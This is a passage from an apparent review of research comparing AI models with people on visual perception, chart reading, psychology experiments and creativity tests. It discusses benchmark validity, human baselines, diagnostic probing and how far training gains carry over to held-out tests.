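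This fits the idea that many failures come from not seeing something. Claude Opus 5 at first named the wrong winner in a video of a rugby match. With the software, it enlarged footage from the first few seconds after the final whistle, found players in white celebrating and chose the right team. Failures from missed cues fell by 29 percent, and those from misidentified objects by 19 percent. In this respect, missed cues resemble perception errors, although Guo and colleagues put them in the other group.

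However, four-fifths of the failures remained. Cases of mistaking overlap in a picture for alignment in space fell only from 102 to 101, because enlarging a flat picture adds no information about depth. In one question, Claude Opus 5 was asked where a hanging light bulb would land relative to a man's body. With only one look at the picture, it correctly said behind him. With the software, it measured the bulb's position to the pixel, drew a vertical line down the picture and concluded that the bulb would land on his head.

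Some models also reasoned far more when they had the software. Claude Opus 5 used about 44,000 tokens of reasoning per task with it and about 2,900 without it, so the gain may not come entirely from looking more closely. More reasoning on its own helped less. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings the team tried, GPT-6 Astra gained about 11 points on Sixth Sense, Claude Opus 5.5 about 6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 3. Kelly and colleagues likewise found that extra reasoning improved performance far less on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks.

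These results make poor vision a likely cause of many failures on both tests, but they don't show how many. A more direct check would be to give the models an accurate written description of each scene, as researchers have done with visual puzzles.

### A third test, with people as the filter

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) also tests things people see easily. Its 2,876 short-answer questions about pictures cover reading text, charts and shapes, following lines, counting and similar skills. GPT-6 Astra again scored highest, with 65.6 percent, among the eight models tested.

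That figure counts a question as solved if at least one of three tries is right, the opposite of First Exam's strict rule. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on a single try is therefore between about 22 percent, if it was right exactly once on each question it solved, and 65.6 percent, if it was right all three times. Even the upper limit is about 30 points below the best single-try scores on First Exam.

Like First Exam, HumanSightBench asks for short, definite answers about visible things. Its low scores show that a test can be very hard for models without requiring free-form answers or inferences about hidden things. The difficulty of the questions within each skill must also matter. First Exam has four mugs without steam, while one HumanSightBench picture has 106 rings of a particular colour to count. GPT-6 Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121. It was right at least once on only 27.5 percent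 of all counting questions.

People might not find that question easy either. Su and colleagues set a 60-second limit per question, so someone would have to count almost two rings a second while ignoring the other colours. They also removed questions that models had already mastered, without stating which models they used or what score counted as mastery. HumanSightBench therefore can't show how often models fail at everyday seeing, as Su and colleagues acknowledge.

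The test also can't measure how far models trail people. Three reviewers answered each question, and the team normally kept it only if all three were right. Su and colleagues don't report a human score, and they were right not to compute one from these answers, because this selection would push it close to 100 percent. If people have a 90 percent chance of getting each of 1,000 candidate questions right, all three reviewers will be right on about 729 of them. The reviewers would then score 100 percent on a test made of those questions, while three new people would still average 90 percent.

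Sixth Sense suggests how large this difference can be. Its reviewers had unanimously approved every reference answer, yet the twenty people who took the test got 93.1 percent right. If people who had not worked on HumanSightBench's questions did equally well on them, GPT-6 Astra would trail them by at least 27 percentage points on a single try. Testing a few dozen such people would replace that guess with a measured gap.

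## Psychology experiments given to many models

Two tests can have the same name but measure different things, as the "perception" tests in Sixth Sense and First Exam did. Campbell and Fiske's first check for this was whether people who do well on one test also tend to do well on the other.

Different tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, know or want, often disagree with each other. In *Minimal coherence among varied theory of mind measures in childhood and adulthood*, preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults took a varied set of these tests, and scores on different tests barely correlated. Soubki and Rambow (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, found that some studies of language models report near-human performance and others almost no ability. They concluded that the tests with high scores are easier than the rest, probably because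 patterns in the questions give away the answers. According to *Position*, a paper on theory-of-mind benchmarks, a model can predict a partner's actions well but respond to them badly, or the reverse.

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) proposed giving models a set of theory-of-mind tasks and checking whether results agree across tasks, both in models and in people. Researchers have since tried this with a much wider range of abilities.

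### Thirteen experiments and 54 models

In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 models text versions of 13 established psychology experiments, sorted into five categories. All the models have openly available weights, so the strongest commercial ones are missing. The human results come from earlier studies that used the original experiments.

| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Working memory | Repeating digits, spotting repeated letters, remembering letters between sums |
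| Cognitive control | Ignoring a misleading word, ignoring misleading symbols, holding back a response |
| Episodic memory | Recalling a word list, rejecting words that were not on a list, remembering who said what |
| Social reasoning | Tracking false beliefs, tracking beliefs about beliefs |
| Metacognition | Rating one's confidence, betting on one's answers |

Most of these experiments compare an easier condition with a harder one. Models often had trouble in the same condition as people, but made different mistakes. In one task, letters appear one at a time, and the right response is "match" if a letter is the same as the one two places back. People and models both sometimes fall for lures, which are letters that match a different recent position. But models also responded "match" to 33 percent of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7 percent for people. Much of the models' seemingly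 human weakness for lures may therefore just be a habit of answering "match".

In the Stroop task, people see a colour word in coloured ink, such as "red" in blue, and name the ink colour. The text version replaces the ink with a label. When word and colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent and models' fell from 93 to 56 percent. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, accuracy fell about as much as people's. Size didn't help with the letter task, where those nine models still gave far more false matches than people.

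Models correctly repeated a list of nine digits 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for people. When the task was to reverse a list of three digits, models were right 61 percent of the time and people 96 percent. Averaging the two results would put models 4 points ahead, although they led by 42 points on the first task and trailed by 35 on the second.

Whether models trail people at recognising their own right answers also depends on how one measures their confidence. Hou and colleagues measured how often a right answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means that confidence carries no information. Models' stated confidence scored 0.57 on average, and people's scored 0.71. When the team instead used the probabilities that models assigned to the two possible answers, the 41 models with enough data scored 0.76, slightly better than people. The two measures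 were only weakly correlated within a model, with a median correlation of 0.16.

The betting task probably didn't measure confidence in most models. After each answer, the model could bet one or two sweets, and 37 of the 54 models always made the same bet. Gemma 3 27B answered 87 percent of the questions correctly but always bet one sweet. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels between runs, 30 of 51 models chose the same letter at least 90 percent of the time, whichever bet it stood for.

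The study's main weakness is that nobody gave the text versions to people. The original Stroop task is hard partly because people have to answer quickly and can't help reading the word, whereas the models had no time limit. In the word-list task, models gave 13.5 of 16 words on the first try and people gave 7.2, because the models could copy from a list that stayed in view while people had to remember it. The other gaps also combine differences between models and people with differences between two versions of a task, and separating them would require giving people the text versions.

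### Testing the category names

If "working memory" names a real ability of models, then a model that is good at one working-memory task should be good at the others, beyond what one would expect from its general level. Hou and colleagues tested all five categories this way:

1. They gave each model one score per task and grouped the models into 23 families, such as Gemma and Llama.
2. They set one family aside and used the averages of the other 22 to learn how the tasks relate.
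3. They predicted the missing family's score on a task, say the letter task, from its general level on the other 12. The general level is a weighted average, with weights that capture as much of the variation between families as possible.
4. They predicted the same score again, now also using how far the family's results on the other working-memory tasks were above or below what its general level suggested.
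5. They repeated this for every task and family and compared the errors of the two predictions.
6. They did all of it again with random categories. There are 600,600 ways to divide 13 tasks into three groups of three and two groups of two, and they tried every one.

Using the psychologists' categories reduced the typical error by 3 percent, from 1.563 to 1.515, with a 95 percent interval from a 6 percent increase to a 6 percent reduction. Random groupings did at least as well 14.6 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold, so the improvement could easily be luck.

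To check whether their method could have missed the categories, Hou and colleagues simulated 100 sets of scores in which tasks from the same category were related about as strongly as in a group of 345 people. In 97 of the 100, no more than 5 percent of random groupings did as well as the real one. The method would probably have detected categories as strong as those in people, but it could have missed weaker ones.

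The task categories aren't very strong in people either. In the same group of 345 people, scores for repeating digits and spotting repeated letters correlated at 0.32, compared with 0.08 in the models. Across the five tasks these people took, Hou and colleagues couldn't rule out that the categories are equally strong in models and people.

A single dimension accounted for 39 percent of the variation in the models' scores, and it correlated 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Kearns found much the same for ordinary benchmarks. Larger models tended to score higher, but they weren't consistently closer to people.

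### One topic, very different results

In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used far more experiments, 258 from 100 papers on everyday reasoning, and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions, such as how much someone is to blame for an accident, have no right answer, so the team measured fit, which is how closely a model's average answers rise and fall with people's from one question to the next. Fit is the square of the correlation, so it runs from 0 to 1.

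Fit is a squared correlation, so it doesn't measure differences in level. A model that gave every character 20 points more blame than people do could have a perfect fit. Squaring also removes the sign, so a model that gave the most blame to the characters people blamed least would also fit well.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average fit, at 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 with images and 0.43 with videos. The fit between two groups of people would typically be more than 0.9. Gemini's results varied greatly within topics such as moral judgement or theory of mind. It matched people almost perfectly on some experiments and did about as well as chance on others, sometimes within a single paper. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to do badly on the same experiments as Gemini, which means that much of the variation must come from the experiments.

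Unreliable human data can't explain the poor results. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with new participants, for 521 participations in all. The new participants' fit with the original ones averaged 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. On the video experiment where Gemini did worst, the new participants' fit was 0.82 and Gemini's was 0.15. On three of the 15 experiments, though, Gemini matched the original participants slightly better than the new ones did.

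Wu and colleagues suggest that an experiment's design would predict a model's fit better than the experiment's topic would. They didn't test this, but CogBattery's weak categories are consistent with it.

### Answering like people and scoring as well as people

Only 11 of the 258 experiments had published accuracy scores. On those, Gemini averaged 0.73 and people 0.79, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.46). With so few experiments, the data are compatible with anything from Gemini trailing by about 0.23 to leading by about 0.11, so they don't show that Gemini and people are equally good.

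A model can be as accurate as people and still predict their answers poorly, because it may get different questions wrong, as the error patterns on chart tests showed. A model that predicted people's answers perfectly would repeat their mistakes, so it couldn't score higher than they do.

When a question has no right answer, a model can differ from people without doing worse. In one CogGym experiment, Fred says his new laptop cost $51, and participants judge how likely various prices are. People gave only about 19 percent to $51 and spread the rest over prices up to $1,001, apparently because they doubted Fred meant it literally. Gemini gave $51 a probability of 100 percent every time. In another experiment, participants saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Every model answered yes, because all the numbers are odd, while only two of 11 people did. Wu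 and colleagues picked these cases because the disagreement was so large, so they aren't typical.

Wu and colleagues argue that models' poor fit to people isn't explained by models reasoning better than people. Across the 11 scored experiments, Gemini's answers were closer to people's where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (a correlation of 0.72). That is good evidence for the claim, for Gemini on these tasks. But Gemini scored slightly below people overall, so the result can't show how human-like a model would be if it scored far above them.

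A model can also predict people's answers better than it imitates them. When Wu and colleagues asked Gemini the same question ten times, its answers varied much less than different people's do. When they asked it to estimate how a group of people would answer, its estimates were closer to the real spread of answers. The typical distance on text experiments fell from 0.29 to 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match. A company that wants to forecast survey results should therefore ask the model for a forecast directly.

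### Four tests of creativity

Creativity tests show the same problem in a smaller set. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, gave more than 50 models four tests that psychologists and AI researchers use:

- **DAT** asks for ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program scores how far apart their meanings are.
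- **CDAT** adds that the words must relate to a cue, such as "rock".
- **PACE** asks for chains of words, each associated with the one before, and scores how far the chain travels.
- **RAT** gives three words, such as "cream", "skate" and "water", and asks for one that goes with all of them ("ice").

The team compared the scores with benchmarks of creative work. They then repeated the comparison after controlling for each model's general capability, measured by its overall ratings from users and its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning. The table gives some of the correlations.

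| Test | Story writing (EQ-Bench) | Story writing, capability removed | Variety of answers (Hivemind) | Scientific ideas (LiveIdeaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAT | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| CDAT | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| PACE | 0.73 | 0.21 | −0.23 | 0.32 |
| RAT | 0.57 | −0.04 | −0.55 | 0.20 |

PACE predicts good stories about as well as DAT does, but mostly because capable models do well on both PACE and stories. After accounting for a model's capability, RAT adds nothing, and only DAT is still a statistically significant predictor of story writing. None of the four tests significantly predicts scientific ideas or greater variety. Some of these comparisons include about 20 models or fewer, so they could have missed real but modest relationships.

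PACE and RAT correlate 0.79 and 0.76 with another writing benchmark, so they must agree with each other to some extent. If both figures came from exactly the same models, the correlation between the two tests would have to be at least 0.20. CDAT has two parts, which measure how varied the words are and how well they suit the cue. These two parts rank the five DeepSeek and Cohere models in exactly opposite orders.

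Schapiro and colleagues also devised a test, DRAT, which asks for ten varied words that could each apply to several scientific terms. It correlated 0.64 with the part of CDAT that measures how well words suit the cue and −0.38 with the part that measures variety. Its correlations with DAT (0.14) and PACE (0.24) could be due to chance. DRAT predicted scientific ideas with a correlation of 0.57 across 21 models, but the correlation fell to 0.24 when the team used everyday terms instead. Because the result depends so much on the choice of terms, it needs to be confirmed with new models.

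The answers help explain why DAT scores don't predict variety. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score, but "quasar" was in 39 of its 40 lists at the lowest randomness setting. Its lists contained only 98 different words out of a possible 400. Command R+, a Cohere model that ranked 14th, used 351. GPT-5.4 is good at making one varied list, but then makes nearly the same one again. Training models to follow instructions seems to encourage this. Across five pairs of models, the trained version scored higher on DAT than the original (81.4 against 77.4) but used about a third as many different words.

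### When an average means something

Researchers often sum up a suite by averaging its tests. How much the average depends on the choice of tests can be worked out from how strongly they correlate. Suppose two teams each choose n tests, and any two tests correlate r across models. The averages of the two suites will then correlate

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Verma and colleagues used with n = 2 for the noise ceiling. With six tests and r = 0.5, the two averages correlate at 0.86, so both teams would rank models in much the same order. With r = 0.05, they correlate at only 0.24, and the ranking depends mostly on which team's tests are used.

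One dimension explains 39 percent of the variation in CogBattery, so its 13 tasks can correlate at most 0.34 on average. At that upper limit, the formula gives a reliability of 0.87. An average over the tasks could therefore rank models quite consistently, but calling it "cognitive ability" would be misleading because so much of what the tasks share is related to model size.

Averaging test scores is hardest to justify when models that do better on one test tend to do worse on another. Models with higher overall ratings tend to write better stories but give less varied answers. GPT-4o scored 1,484 on the story benchmark and 0.12 on Hivemind's measure of variety, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 840 and 0.19. Which model has the higher average creativity score depends on the weight given to each benchmark.

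The best argument for averages is that single results are noisy. Gemini's fit on the 15 repeated CogGym experiments has a standard deviation of about 0.26. An average of five of them would typically be off by about 0.12, and an unlucky choice of five could be off by much more, since the five best average 0.89 and the five worst 0.32. The average over the 91 text experiments has a standard error of only 0.03. Averages over a fixed set are also useful for tracking progress, because every model is tested on the same questions.

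A small standard error only means that similar experiments would give a similar average. Other kinds of experiment could give a different one, and close rankings can still change. Gemini leads Grok 4.3 by 0.59 to 0.52 on all the text experiments, but Grok leads by 0.60 to 0.59 on the 80 where Wu and colleagues could estimate how consistent people's answers were.

The choice of experiments may not be the only reason for that change. On video, Gemini averages 0.43 over 85 experiments and 0.23 over 62 of them. If Gemini answered all 85, its average on the other 23 would have to be 0.97, which is higher than people's agreement with one another. The two sets of figures probably differ in some other way, such as missing answers or an older version of the data.

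An average of tests that don't correlate can still be useful if there is a good reason for the weights. A consumer price index averages the prices of rent and bread, which can move separately, because statisticians know roughly how much households spend on each. A company could likewise weight tests by how often its staff do each kind of task. The designers of most suites instead count every test or every question equally.

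GGR, a test with 13 questions, accounts for more than half of GPT-4V's average gap on the five CHART-6 tests with a stated value for valid responses. The average gap was −0.19, and would be −0.10 without GGR. Leaving out any other single test changes it by no more than about 0.03.

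## From a measured gap to a better model

An average over a suite can't tell developers what to fix. The separate results are more useful, and developers can work from them in four steps:

1. Find the tests, graph types or tasks where the gap is large.
2. Work out what causes the errors there.
3. Change the model or its input.
4. Test the model again, on a test that played no part in choosing the change.

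Researchers have studied all of these steps, but mostly in separate projects with different models, so no one has followed a single gap from the first step to the last.

Measuring a gap only shows where to look. GPT-4V's largest gap in CHART-6 was on GGR. Exact scoring may account for much of that gap, and rescoring some answers to check takes far less work than retraining a model.

### Accuracy or human-like behaviour

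Verma and colleagues mainly want models that read charts the way people do, for use in psychology, whereas a company that wants to automate chart reading needs accurate answers. Older theories of chart reading are often too vague to run as a program, or they cover only a few kinds of chart. A model that takes the chart itself as input could make predictions about any chart, and researchers could check those predictions against people's answers.

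The two aims can conflict. On CALVI's misleading charts, a company wants a model that gets every item right, while a psychologist wants one that makes the same mistakes as people. The gap between model and human scores measures progress towards the company's aim, and the correlation between their error patterns measures progress towards the psychologist's.

Researchers trying to improve models have mostly measured accuracy, but a change that raises accuracy may make a model less like a person. Das and colleagues' four-step prompt, for example, requires a model to copy the whole chart into a table before answering, which few people would do.

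### Where the coordinates get lost

A typical vision-language model has three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, an adapter converts these into a form the language part can use, and the language part writes the answer. Errors can start in any of them. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues, 2025) tried to find out which part was responsible. Judith Fan and Christopher Potts worked on both this paper and CHART-6.

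The FUGU test has 3,968 questions about 768 very simple scatter plots. Each plot has 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points, and each point has its own combination of shape and colour, such as a red square. The points lie at whole-number positions on axes that run from 0 to 8. The questions are of five kinds: how many points there are, where one point is, how far apart two points are, which point is highest or lowest on an axis, and what the average position is.

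Three open models, LLaMA-3.2, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, got 55, 56 and 69 percent right. All three always counted one point correctly but never 16. FUGU has no human scores, but most people can count 16 shapes.

Tartaglini and colleagues noticed that models often listed the points' coordinates before doing arithmetic, so they tested that step separately. LLaMA-3.2 listed 91 percent of the coordinates correctly on the simplest plots and 20 percent on crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy also fell to 20 percent, from a peak of 60. InternVL3 made few mistakes even on crowded plots.

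The team then gave the models the correct coordinates. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision did much better, so they could do much of the arithmetic. Using the coordinates they had listed themselves helped them only a little or made them worse. InternVL3's scores changed little, as expected, since it already reads coordinates well.

The team used linear probes to test whether the vision encoder had captured the coordinates. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from a model's internal numbers. Here, each probe predicted the position of one object, such as the red square, from the numbers in one layer of the model. The team trained the probes on 1,200 plots and tested them on 400 others with the object in positions not used in training, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorising positions.

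In the vision encoder, probes found the right position 100 percent of the time for all three models, even on plots where the model's own answer was wrong. In the language part, probe accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered. It rose from layer to layer in LLaMA-3.2 but never reached the encoder's level, and it stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which was also the best at listing coordinates. Tartaglini and colleagues concluded that the main problem is in passing information from the vision part to the language part.

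The perfect scores in the encoder are strong evidence that the positions were available there. The lower scores in the language part are harder to interpret, because the positions could still be present in a form that a simple probe can't read. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information.

The team therefore also tried activation patching, which changes a model's internal numbers to see whether its answer changes. They ran a model on two plots and copied some of the encoder's numbers from the first run into the second. If the model then gave the answer that suited the first plot, the copied numbers must have mattered. In the encoder's first layer, copying only the parts of the image that contained points worked every time, but copying them that early amounts to swapping the pictures. In deeper layers, copying those parts worked less often, and copying the whole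 layer worked better than copying either the points or everything else alone. By then, information about the points had spread across the image, which may make it harder for the language part of the model to collect.

### How far the diagnosis extends

Giving models the correct coordinates made them worse at harder questions. Tartaglini and colleagues found this on all four of their tasks, which asked about correlations, clusters, the type of curve and outliers in plots with 16 to 128 points. A developer who had tested the change only on simple questions would have adopted it without seeing this harm. The four-step prompt of Das and colleagues could also fail on harder questions. It worked on both original and altered VLAT charts, but the two sets share the same questions, so this doesn't show that it would help with a plot of 128 points.

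Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) place more of the blame on the encoder. In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, they found that training models to follow instructions made them better at extracting information from the encoder's output, but that the encoder remained a critical bottleneck. Both findings could be right, because FUGU's encoder only has to place large coloured shapes on a coarse grid, while a real chart may have thin lines and tiny labels. They also found that the encoder's output contains far more information than linear methods can extract, which is another reason not to conclude from a probe's failure that the information is missing.

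Tartaglini and colleagues also tested whether the models only lacked training on these tasks. Training on up to 100,000 examples of the simple and harder tasks raised the models' scores from 54, 59 and 67 percent to 78, 78 and 86 percent. Because none came close to 100 percent, the team suspects that the models' architecture limits them.

Results from other models make a general limit less likely. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 95 percent on the simple tasks without the extra training, and Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, averaged 84 percent. The architecture may still limit the three main models, or they may need different training. The harder tasks are further from solved: GPT-5 had the best average, at 85 percent.

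GPT-5's results on the simple tasks illustrate why developers should first look for ordinary causes, such as a limit on reply length. The model read every position correctly and got 99.8 percent of the distances right, but only 19.7 percent of the averages. A model that can read positions and calculate distances should also be able to add coordinates and divide. The team limited replies to 1,000 tokens. If that limit applied to GPT-5 and included its reasoning, the model may have run out of tokens on questions that involve every point. It also scored only 69.6 percent on finding the highest or lowest point, which requires checking them all.

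### Adding labels to the picture

Developers can sometimes improve a model's answers by changing only its input. *Diagnosing the Reference Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model may see every shape in a picture but lose track of which ones it has counted. The "reference gap" is this difficulty in keeping track, not a difference between models and people.

The ReGap-Bench test has 200 scenes for each of five tasks. Every scene comes in a plain version and in versions with numbers, grey shading or faint grid lines, while the question and answer stay the same. Five models were tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini.

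Adding suitable marks to the images improved accuracy on every task. Numbering the shapes raised accuracy at counting them by 6 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Putting numerals on clock faces raised accuracy at sorting clocks by time by 8.5 to 25 points. Grid lines added 2 to 5.5 points when models had to predict where a figure would end up after a series of moves and rotations.

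Additions to the picture that didn't suit the task helped little or lowered scores. On the counting task, adding numbers raised scores by 11.3 points on average and shading raised them by 1.7, while grid lines lowered them by 4.1. So the benefit of numbering can't come just from having more marks in the picture.

The models' replies suggest why numbering the shapes in a picture helps models count them. When the shapes had no numbers, GPT-5.4 mini described them vaguely in 84.5 percent of its replies, with phrases such as "on the left side", and sometimes counted the same shape twice. When the shapes were numbered, it used the numbers in 86 percent of its replies, and its accuracy rose by about 17 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained only 6 points, but it had already been making up its own numbers in about half its replies.

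The clock results, which include the largest gain, are weaker evidence that models lose track. Numerals helped models read each clock, a step that comes before comparing them. Gemini's share of readings within five minutes of the right time rose from 58 to 83 percent, and Claude's rose from 11 to 29 percent. The models may just have had trouble judging the angle of the hands, which is a problem of perception.

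Numbering the shapes also helped larger models. It added between 9 and 23.5 points in six versions of Qwen3-VL, which ranged from 2 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the gain did not shrink steadily as the models grew.

People would probably also count more accurately with numbered shapes, so none of this shows that the labelled pictures bring models closer to people. Measuring the gap would require giving people the same labelled pictures.

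Chen and colleagues tested their method on CartoMapQA, another team's set of questions about street maps. They gave an agent based on GPT-5.5 written rules for choosing what to add to a map, two example pictures of each type of addition, and a script for drawing it. The agent marked the map in 57 of 100 tasks. When the published results are weighted by the number of tasks, its average score rises from about 76 to 80 percent. The gain is encouraging, but it is equivalent to only about four tasks, so it could be luck.

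### Training on problems that a model fails only as pictures

The visual puzzles showed that a model can solve a problem in text but fail when the same problem is presented as an image. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) uses such failures as training material.

They first gave models 500 mathematics problems, both as text and as pictures of the text. Qwen3-VL-8B got 75.5 percent right from text and 70.9 percent from pictures. When it first copied out the words in the picture and then worked from that copy, it got 76.4 percent. It could evidently read the problems and solve them, so its lower score when working directly from pictures agrees with the finding of Tartaglini and colleagues that information can reach the vision encoder without the language part making good use of it.

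They also point out that Qwen3-VL-8B had copied the problem correctly in 92 percent of its wrong answers to the pictures, but this figure is less informative. The model copied 97 percent of all the problems correctly, so the figure would be high even if copying errors mattered a great deal. It got 11 of the 16 miscopied problems wrong (69 percent), compared with 27 percent of the rest. The better evidence is that its score recovered when it worked from its own copy.

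The training method, TIGER, starts with about 45,000 mathematics problems in text form and makes a picture of each. The model tries both versions, and TIGER keeps the problems that the model solves as text but fails as pictures. The model then writes several answers to each of those pictures, and the training reinforces the answers that score better than the others for the same picture. Answers score points for being correct and for having the required format.

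Lau and colleagues trained four models this way. The table shows the average gain in percentage points on each test.

| Test | Material | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems as pictures of text | 12.4 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems as pictures of text | 7.4 |
| MathVerse | Mathematics with diagrams | 5.7 |
| MathVision | Mathematics with pictures | 4.3 |
| EMMA | Science, coding and other subjects | 2.8 |
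| MMMU | Questions from many academic subjects | 2.5 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with pictures | 2.4 |
| MMStar | General questions about pictures | 1.6 |
| RoboSpatial-Home | Where things are in a room | 1.5 |
| ChartQAPro | Charts | 1.0 |

The team used none of these tests for training, yet all four models improved on every one, which is unlikely to be luck. The gains were generally smaller on tests that were less like the training problems. They were smallest on ChartQAPro, which asks questions about charts, where the models got about one more question in a hundred right. The test itself did not change, so any gap between these models and people on it narrowed by the same amount, whatever people would score.

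Part of the improvement came from extra training in mathematics. Lau and colleagues trained the same models on the same problems in text form. Over the first seven tests in the table except MMMU, this raised the average score by 2.7 points, compared with 5.8 for training on pictures. Training on the same number of randomly chosen problems gave a result 3.1 points lower than TIGER's, so the choice of problems also mattered.

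### MatCha and Pix2Struct

CHART-6 happens to include one model, Pix2Struct, both before and after extra training. The later version, MatCha, was also trained to recover the table or code behind a chart and to answer mathematics questions shown as pictures.

*MatCha* (2022) reports that this raised the score on ChartQA from 56.0 to 64.2 percent. On eight other tests, which used material such as textbook diagrams, scanned documents and screenshots, MatCha did better than Pix2Struct on five and slightly worse on three. However, both models had further training for each test beforehand. The results show that the chart and mathematics training was a good starting point for learning those tests, but not how much it helps on a test the model hasn't been trained for.

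CALVI is closer to a test of that kind, and the extra training didn't help there when only valid responses counted. Pix2Struct, which didn't have that training, came first of the eight models. Verma and colleagues plot the two models' scores on the other five tests but don't discuss the difference.

Even the CALVI result is uncertain, because the two models may not have given valid answers to the same items. If MatCha gave valid but wrong answers to hard items that Pix2Struct did not answer validly, those items would lower only MatCha's score. Comparing the models only on items that both answered validly would remove this problem.

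### Training towards a test

A model that trains on material much like a test can learn the test's usual charts, wording and answers, so its score may rise more than the ability being tested. *Synthesize Step-by-Step* (2024) raised MatCha's score on ChartQA's human-written questions from 38 to 54 percent by adding computer-generated questions to its training data. The higher score can't show whether MatCha became better at reading charts in general or only at answering questions like ChartQA's.

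The usual reply is that developers can keep separately built tests aside and use them to check. Results in *ChartMind* (2025), which introduced another chart test, show how much this can reveal:

| Model | Specialises in charts | ChartQA | ChartMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyChart | Yes | 82.9% | 5.4% |
| ChartLlama | Yes | 69.7% | 20.5% |
| ChartInstruct | Yes | 61.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | No | 83.1% | 57.1% |
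| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 22.7% | 34.8% |

TinyChart and Qwen2-VL were almost equal on ChartQA, but Qwen2-VL scored more than ten times as high on ChartMind. LLaVA-1.5 was far behind the three specialised models on ChartQA but ahead of them on ChartMind. The ChartMind percentages are consistent with a set of 112 questions. TinyChart would have answered 6 of these correctly and LLaVA-1.5 would have answered 39, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

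These results are good evidence that a separate test can expose a score that doesn't carry over, but they don't show why it doesn't. TinyChart may have read the charts badly, or it may have failed to follow unfamiliar instructions after so much practice with ChartQA's short answers. A score as low as 5 percent makes trouble with the instructions or answer format quite likely. Reading the model's replies would help identify the cause.

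In TIGER, by contrast, held-out tests confirmed part of the improvement but gave a smaller estimate of it. The gain was 12 points on MATH-500 but only one point on charts.

Failing a separate test is stronger evidence of a problem than passing it is of ability, because the separate test may have the same weaknesses as the first. Public tests can also end up in a model's training data by accident, as CharXiv did.

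A test also stops being an independent check once developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a team trains 20 versions that all have a 70 percent chance of getting any question right, and tries each on 125 questions. The best of them will typically score about 78 percent through luck alone, and that version would score about 70 percent on a fresh test. CHART-6 chose its sampling settings using VLAT, so VLAT can't serve as an independent check on those settings, but the other five tests can.

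A separate test must also be large enough to detect the improvement. If a change to a model switches 10 percent of its answers between right and wrong, some in each direction, the standard error of the change in its score is about √(0.10/n) for n items. For all 851 items in CHART-6, that is 1.1 percentage points, so even the whole suite couldn't reliably detect a gain as small as TIGER's on charts. For GGR's 13 items, it is almost 9 points.

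Developers who want human-like models face the same problem. They could train a model on people's answers to one test until it made the same mistakes, but it might have learned only which of those questions people get wrong. To check, they would need people's answers to different charts and questions. CHART-6 has human answers for every item, so a team could train a model on some of its tests and check it on the others. HOLF and HOLF-Multi would have to be kept together, either for training or for checking, because they use the same eight datasets.
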